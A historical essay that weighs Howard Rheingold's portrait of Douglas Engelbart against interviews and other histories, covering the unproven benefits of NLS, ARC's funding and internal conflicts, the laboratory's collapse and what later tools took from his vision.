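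The 1968 demonstration didn't prove that NLS made anyone better at solving problems. Rheingold writes that ARC's work was "only corroborating" what Engelbart had known for years, that computers can help intellectual workers think better. Engelbart was more careful in his January 1969 report to NASA, which covered about two years of work before the demonstration. He called the project's experiments exploratory and said that ARC could not yet give "conclusive assessments" of any of them. He thought each user would need hundreds of hours on NLS before anyone could judge its value.

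ARC had modified NLS to record every action a user took, timed to the nearest hundredth of a second, and had used the recordings to settle a technical question about the system's speed. Engelbart also planned to measure people's skills and study how they carried out common tasks, but he put this off until the new computer was running smoothly. He didn't expect the first year of this work to show how to assess intuitive leaps, which he considered fundamental to intellectual work. By the time of the demonstration, ARC had carefully measured how fast people could point at a word but had reported no comparable test of how well they solved problems.

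It relied instead on testimony. Staff generally agreed that they now wrote up their projects as they went along, and that this helped the work. Engelbart also included notes he had written in NLS after eight hours at the screen. He found that he wrote faster and more freely because he could type several possible words and choose among them later. He could also file a stray thought within seconds, when before it would have stayed on his mind all day. His notes are good evidence of what the system was like to use, but he had more reason than anyone to believe in it.

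Engelbart didn't rush to test NLS on beginners because he thought people should decide whether the training was worthwhile only after some users had become really skilled. He compared NLS to a bicycle, which takes some hours of practice that a tricycle doesn't. A test on novices would have underestimated the system's value, but the people who became skilled at ARC had chosen to work there and had stayed, so their enthusiasm probably exaggerated it. A fair test would have needed outsiders with ordinary jobs, trained for long enough to become skilled and compared with similar people using paper. According to the Computer History Museum, many outsiders who used NLS over the ARPANET found it hard to learn.

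The audience's excitement also faded quickly. Engelbart told Eklund (1994), in *Interview with Douglas Engelbart*, that he had expected a year of growing interest. Visitors said "Wow" and found the work very interesting, but they saw no connection to their own future, as if they had watched people in a laboratory strap on devices that let them levitate.

### What bootstrapping cost the staff

ARC's staff depended on NLS for their daily work, and it kept changing. Rheingold says the aim was a system that would "transcend itself every six to eight months". Each new version could mean new commands, new methods and sometimes a new role in the group. He writes that this was exhilarating in the 1960s, but that by the early 1970s it had become a forced march.

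In the 1970s ARC began providing NLS to outside customers over the network, through cheaper terminals. On principle, the staff gave up their own fast displays and built-in graphics so that they would have to use the same service as their customers. This fit the idea of bootstrapping, because they would notice the customers' problems, but it made their own tools slower.

Fadiman, the psychologist who observed the laboratory, was also there to help the staff cope with all this. Rheingold calls him an "observer-catalyst-therapist". Fadiman concluded that being augmented was a form of altered consciousness that required no drugs. He also found that people resisted learning the system, partly from a general fear of the unknown, and resisted giving it up just as strongly once they had adopted it.

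Rheingold doesn't say how many people Fadiman observed or how he reached these conclusions. But the pattern matches what ARC had reported before Fadiman arrived. Readers had at first disliked the numbered statements and then come to prefer them, and Engelbart had told NASA that no practised user would be willing to go back to text without that structure. People also resisted the journal at first, but most came to rely on it.

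The second half of Fadiman's finding doesn't prove that NLS worked. People may cling to a tool because it helps them think, because they spent months learning it, or because all their files are in it. ARC's staff had all three reasons to stay with NLS, and their reluctance to give it up doesn't show which mattered most.

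## Was Engelbart isolated and neglected?

The loneliness in Rheingold's title covers three complaints: that Engelbart had no colleagues who shared his idea, that institutions gave him little attention or money, and that the computer industry took his devices but ignored their purpose. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a researcher can be lonely despite good funding or misunderstood despite fame.

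### Colleagues

In Rheingold's account, Engelbart's isolation began at Berkeley, where he went for his doctorate after leaving Ames in 1951. He kept asking whether he could connect the computer the department was building to a keyboard and use it to teach people. The psychologists liked the idea, but computers were outside their field, and the engineers told him it would never work. Engelbart told Lowood and Adams much the same in 1986, adding that Paul Morton, who ran the computer project, thought Engelbart's courses in symbolic logic were a waste. When he tried his ideas on literature students at parties, they would excuse themselves to refill their glasses.

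The engineers had their reasons. Engelbart recalled that the best computer of the time ran for about five minutes between failures, and that astronomers and engineers were still eager to use it. Giving such a machine to someone learning to type would have seemed absurd. He compared his position to talking about helicopters while other people were trying to get the first aeroplanes off the ground.

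Rheingold writes that Hewlett-Packard, then a maker of electronic instruments, offered Engelbart a job during this period. Engelbart drove off elated, but on the way home he stopped at a phone booth to ask Barney Oliver, the head of research, whether the company planned to go into computers. Oliver said no, and Engelbart turned the job down.

The fuller version he gave Lowood and Adams is mostly about patents, though the episode sounds like a rebuff. He had gone to the company with the gas-filled switching devices from his doctoral research, and they had to settle who would own them. David Packard proposed that anything Engelbart disclosed in his first six months would remain his, with royalties if the company used it. Engelbart thought this beautifully fair. He hoped the job would eventually lead to augmentation, but he doesn't mention telling anyone there about that idea, so the company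 can hardly have rejected it.

Rheingold leaves out that Engelbart next started his own company, Digital Techniques. He hoped the devices would earn enough to pay for his real work. His backers asked SRI to evaluate the devices, and SRI concluded that solid-state electronics would overtake them. The partners carried on as consultants until Engelbart, who was losing sleep, pulled out because a business would take all his time. He also wrote to Stanford offering to teach computer design. A dean replied that computers were a service activity and had no place in the engineering curriculum.

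That left SRI, where he had to wait three months or more for an answer. In Rheingold's version, a man who interviewed him there warned him not to tell anyone else about his idea because it would sound too crazy. Engelbart repeated the story to Lowood and Adams, adding that the man doubted SRI would hire him if he talked about it there. Once hired, he liked arguing around the coffee machine, worked well with several engineers on magnetic computer parts, and saw them socially. But he couldn't think of anyone who would discuss his larger plan with him.

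When Engelbart looked further afield for support, people interpreted his plan in terms of their own subjects. One information-retrieval researcher accused him of giving fancy names to information retrieval. Allen Newell was a founder of artificial intelligence research, and as Engelbart remembered it, Newell's group saw no need for special tools if the machines themselves were going to be smart. A paper Engelbart gave to documentation specialists in 1960 got no response. He then found a RAND report arguing that a new field needs its own conceptual framework before outsiders can understand it, and he stopped looking for allies. His isolation while writing the 1962 report was therefore partly his own choice, though he made it after several years of discouragement.

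Rheingold is right about the isolation of those years. It eased once Engelbart had money to hire people.

### Attention and money

Rheingold writes that "total silence" greeted the framework, although he adds that the few people listening were the right ones. But the Air Force office that sponsored the 1962 report had begun funding Engelbart in 1959. Its grant covered about half of what he needed, and SRI soon made up the rest. The small office also supported a man simulating how gnats cluster, and people asked Engelbart whether he realised what company he was in.

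Other funders turned him down. He told Eklund that the National Institute of Mental Health found his proposal very interesting but refused it because there were no sophisticated programmers in Palo Alto. When Licklider arrived at ARPA in late 1962, Engelbart was "figuratively standing at the door" with his report and a proposal, as he put it in the conference history that Irby introduced. He had a funded project by early 1963, which was unusually quick for so strange a proposal.

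Rheingold's account of the money is unreliable. He writes that in 1964 Taylor, by then at ARPA, offered a million dollars towards a time-sharing computer and about half a million a year for research. Engelbart told Lowood and Adams that ARPA's support began in 1963, under Licklider, with a contract for a couple of hundred thousand dollars. The contract required him to use a computer in Santa Monica, hundreds of miles away, which kept crashing. After a bad first year, Licklider offered less, too little to pay for both a small staff and a computer. Taylor, who was still at NASA, rescued the project with $80,000.

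Engelbart mentions no million-dollar offer in his account of those years, and he would probably not have been so short of money if he had received one. Rheingold's figures may come from a later award, since ARC got its time-sharing computer only in the second half of the decade, when Taylor ran ARPA's computing office. In 1987 Lowood brought up the mistaken story that Taylor had started the ARPA funding. Engelbart wondered whether it had come through Rheingold, but Lowood had seen it elsewhere earlier.

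SRI's managers knew Engelbart too well to need the organisation chart that Rheingold imagines them consulting. By Engelbart's account, they had passed him over for at least one review, and he suspected they were deciding whether to fire him. When the ARPA contract came in, they made someone else project leader. Engelbart's manager told him he could speak to the project's staff only when the manager was in the room. The new leader had users type "DELETE WORD" in full, and Engelbart could not persuade him that D and W would be enough. This went on for about a year and made Engelbart miserable. It is better evidence of mistreatment than anything in Rheingold's chapter.

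After that, the funding grew. By 1967 ARPA, NASA and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center were funding the laboratory as one coordinated programme. Fong, in *ARPA Does Windows*, argues that popular histories trace the personal computer to Xerox, Apple and Microsoft and overlook the government agencies that paid for much of the early work. Engelbart was not neglected in the 1960s, since those agencies were funding him.

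The description fits the years after 1977 much better. Tymshare kept Engelbart away from its customers because it feared they would ask for expensive changes. At McDonnell Douglas he got himself attached to a small office in St. Louis whose head he never met, and he went about four years without a raise. He left in 1989 and founded the Bootstrap Institute with his daughter Christina to promote his ideas. In 1994 he told Eklund that he felt as if he had been in Siberia, with no organisation and no research funding. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Exclusive interview with seminal 1960s computer visionary Doug Engelbart* shows him still looking for money years later.

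Engelbart still received honours after Rheingold's chapter, which describes him as neither rich nor famous. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him and his colleagues its Software System Award for NLS in 1991, according to the Online Archive of California. In 1997 he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and the $500,000 Lemelson-MIT Prize. President Clinton presented him with the National Medal of Technology in December 2000.

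Rheingold nevertheless repeated the complaint in *Technology Review* in July 2013, the month Engelbart died. He wrote that Engelbart had laboured for most of his career to get anyone to take his idea seriously. Mark Bernstein, who designs hypertext software, replied that this went "way too far" and that "everyone took Engelbart very seriously indeed". In Bernstein's experience, Engelbart always got a thoughtful hearing, which Ted Nelson did not.

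Bernstein was speaking from his own experience, so his reply can't speak for the Berkeley engineers or the SRI managers of 1963. He and Rheingold are both partly right about the later years. People listened to Engelbart with respect and gave him prizes, but hardly anyone funded the programme he was describing.

### How the laboratory came apart

Rheingold writes that several of Engelbart's most important recruits, including Bill English and Jeff Rulifson, left for Xerox PARC in the early 1970s. Those who stayed were dividing into engineers, who cared mainly about the technology, and people who saw augmentation as part of the counterculture. SRI's managers, whose clients included the Defense Department and large corporations, disliked the long hair and the rumours of drugs. In Rheingold's account, ARPA then ended its support for the laboratory in 1975, the staff shrank, and SRI sold the system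 to Tymshare in 1977.

The historians Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, found much more in the laboratory's journal, where the staff had recorded everything, including their quarrels. They assign a large role to the Network Information Center, which Rheingold mentions only as a sign of success. In 1967 Engelbart had volunteered ARC to run this service for ARPANET users, and his staff were unhappy about it. He hoped its users would take up NLS and become the next group for him to augment, but most of them wanted a library.

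By January 1972 Richard Watson, who had recently joined ARC, was reporting that people elsewhere on the network considered it "somewhat of a joke". In October 1973 he wrote that the information center often came second to ARC's own aims, and that the staff tended to see users' needs in terms of what NLS could do. Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the center, replied that her group was treated as a "foster child". People outside ARC used simpler mail programs and never adopted the ones in NLS.

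Engelbart tried to repair relations among the staff with another experiment. In January 1972 he divided everyone into four discussion groups, called PODs, which had to meet for at least two hours a week. Members talked about raising children and philosophies of life, and then about Engelbart. One group complained that he "goes off in a corner and hatches ideas" and gave the others too little say in setting goals. After six months the chairman of the organising committee wrote, "Frankly we don't know what the hell is going on." An outside consultant concluded that the staff's relationships with Engelbart dominated the workplace more than was usual elsewhere.

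Some staff then turned to Erhard Seminars Training, or EST, a commercial self-awareness course with a reputation for humiliating its students. Engelbart offered to pay half the fee, and he later served on EST's board. Bardini and Friedewald's account of what followed depends largely on a fictionalised version that Jacques Vallée published in 1982. They interpret it through a theory of how crowds choose scapegoats, with Engelbart as the last victim. Vallée told them he stood by the story, and other staff remembered the episode vividly. In *Bootstrapping*, a review of Bardini's earlier book on Engelbart, Bernstein (2024) was uncomfortable that so much evidence came from a novelised source, but he noted that the electronic records supported it. The memos are enough to show that the staff were unhappy with Engelbart's leadership, and the scapegoat theory adds little to them.

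The end of ARPA's support was also less sudden than Rheingold suggests. Bardini and Friedewald date it to 1974. Engelbart wrote that ARPA and the Rome center gave significant support until 1977, but that from 1974 it went increasingly to applications for other organisations and to goals that other people had set. His own line of research "virtually stopped". The dates may differ because he lost control of the money before the support ended.

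Rheingold says the subscribers to ARC's NLS service, which began in 1974, were corporations, but the Doug Engelbart Institute says they were mostly government clients. The service made ARC fit in even less well at SRI, where most laboratories were loose groups of researchers moving between short contracts. Engelbart compared these laboratories to a farmers' market. He was running one long project with an expensive machine, which he thought was no stranger than running an observatory.

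SRI removed Engelbart as director in the autumn of 1976, about six weeks after his house had burned down. Rheingold leaves this out. Engelbart told Eklund that the biggest move of staff to PARC came then, and about fourteen of his people ended up there. SRI meant to close the laboratory, but he and his colleagues persuaded it to auction the system instead. Tymshare won, and Engelbart thought it got a bargain. Tymshare then cut the work he cared about most, including the group of outside users he had built to test new ways of working.

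### Why it failed

Rheingold leans toward the view, often voiced by Engelbart's admirers, that the world wasn't ready for him. But he also reports, ahead of later historians, that Engelbart managed people poorly, that NLS was too complex, and that younger staff had come to prefer personal computers.

Personal computers drew away ARC's designers, not its customers, since hardly anyone could buy one before the laboratory was already in trouble. PARC had the Alto running in 1973, and a computer for each person was more exciting to build than another shared system. In *Working Together*, Engelbart and Lehtman conceded that the shift to personal computers was partly a reaction to slow, overloaded time-sharing machines, but they thought it had set back tools for groups.

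The complexity of NLS mattered too. The people who passed over its mail program were computer professionals on the same network, many funded by the same agency, and were probably as sympathetic as any outsiders Engelbart could have found. If they preferred something simpler, it is hard to blame only an unready public. But some outsiders did learn the system. Christina Engelbart says thousands of people in industry and government used NLS and its successor over more than two decades.

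The strongest explanation is the conflict between research and service, which Engelbart's management made worse. Bootstrapping required ARC to keep changing its system, while the people who depended on the system wanted it to stay stable and do what they asked. Memos from 1972 and 1973 described this problem before ARPA redirected its money, so the loss of funding can't have caused it. Engelbart admitted that he had never understood the "great collapse". He thought ARC's staff, sponsors, clients and managers had all expected different things. He added that the market isn't to blame when someone fails to sell it something it isn't ready for.

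### The devices and their purpose

In 2010 someone asked Engelbart how much of his vision people had put into practice, and he answered, half-jokingly, "3.6%". Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart* tells this story and also says that he died feeling he had failed. Karabeg's lecture slides, *Doug Engelbart's Unfinished Revolution* (2014), present the figure as what Engelbart felt at the end of his life and ask what the other 96.4% was. A half-joking answer is weak evidence of his feelings, but it does show that he thought most of the work remained undone.

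Engelbart complained to Eklund that PARC's researchers took the mouse and a few other things but felt a positive antipathy to NLS. On one visit they proudly showed him electronic mail that did less than ARC's had done since 1970. He also said that the Alto was networked but didn't give people a shared place to work.

Yet the people at PARC can't simply have misunderstood him. Some had spent years building NLS, and Taylor, who recruited many of the others, had funded it. They knew what Engelbart wanted and chose to build something that one person could learn quickly. He had good reason to think they gave up too much, but he and they understood each other fairly well. The word "misunderstood" fits the later industry better, since people there copied the devices from PARC and had often never heard of augmentation.

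The software developer Dave Winer rejected the idea that Engelbart's revolution was unfinished. Bernstein quotes his reply to Rheingold's 2013 article: "The work continues." Winer's examples were outlining programs such as ThinkTank and MORE, blogging tools such as WordPress, Twitter, and the web itself. He had written several of the outliners, so he was partly defending his own work. But they are a fair example, because they let people fold, unfold and rearrange a hierarchy of text, much as NLS did. Bernstein agreed with Winer but regretted that people had used so much of their new power to typeset memos and impress managers.

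Winer lists only tools. Engelbart also wanted organisations to keep redesigning their methods and training along with their tools, and a blogging program doesn't make anyone do that. By this standard 3.6% may be too low, but Winer's examples don't show that the rest is under way.

Engelbart's own mood varied. Bardini and Friedewald describe him as bitter in the early 1990s, when he was working from two offices lent by the mouse manufacturer Logitech, but no longer bitter once the web had brought attention back to his work. At his Stanford seminar in 2000, recorded in the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Engelbart Colloquium at Stanford University*, he was still asking, "Why aren't I getting across?" He said he didn't know. But the web was moving fast, and he thought people might now be close enough to see what he meant.
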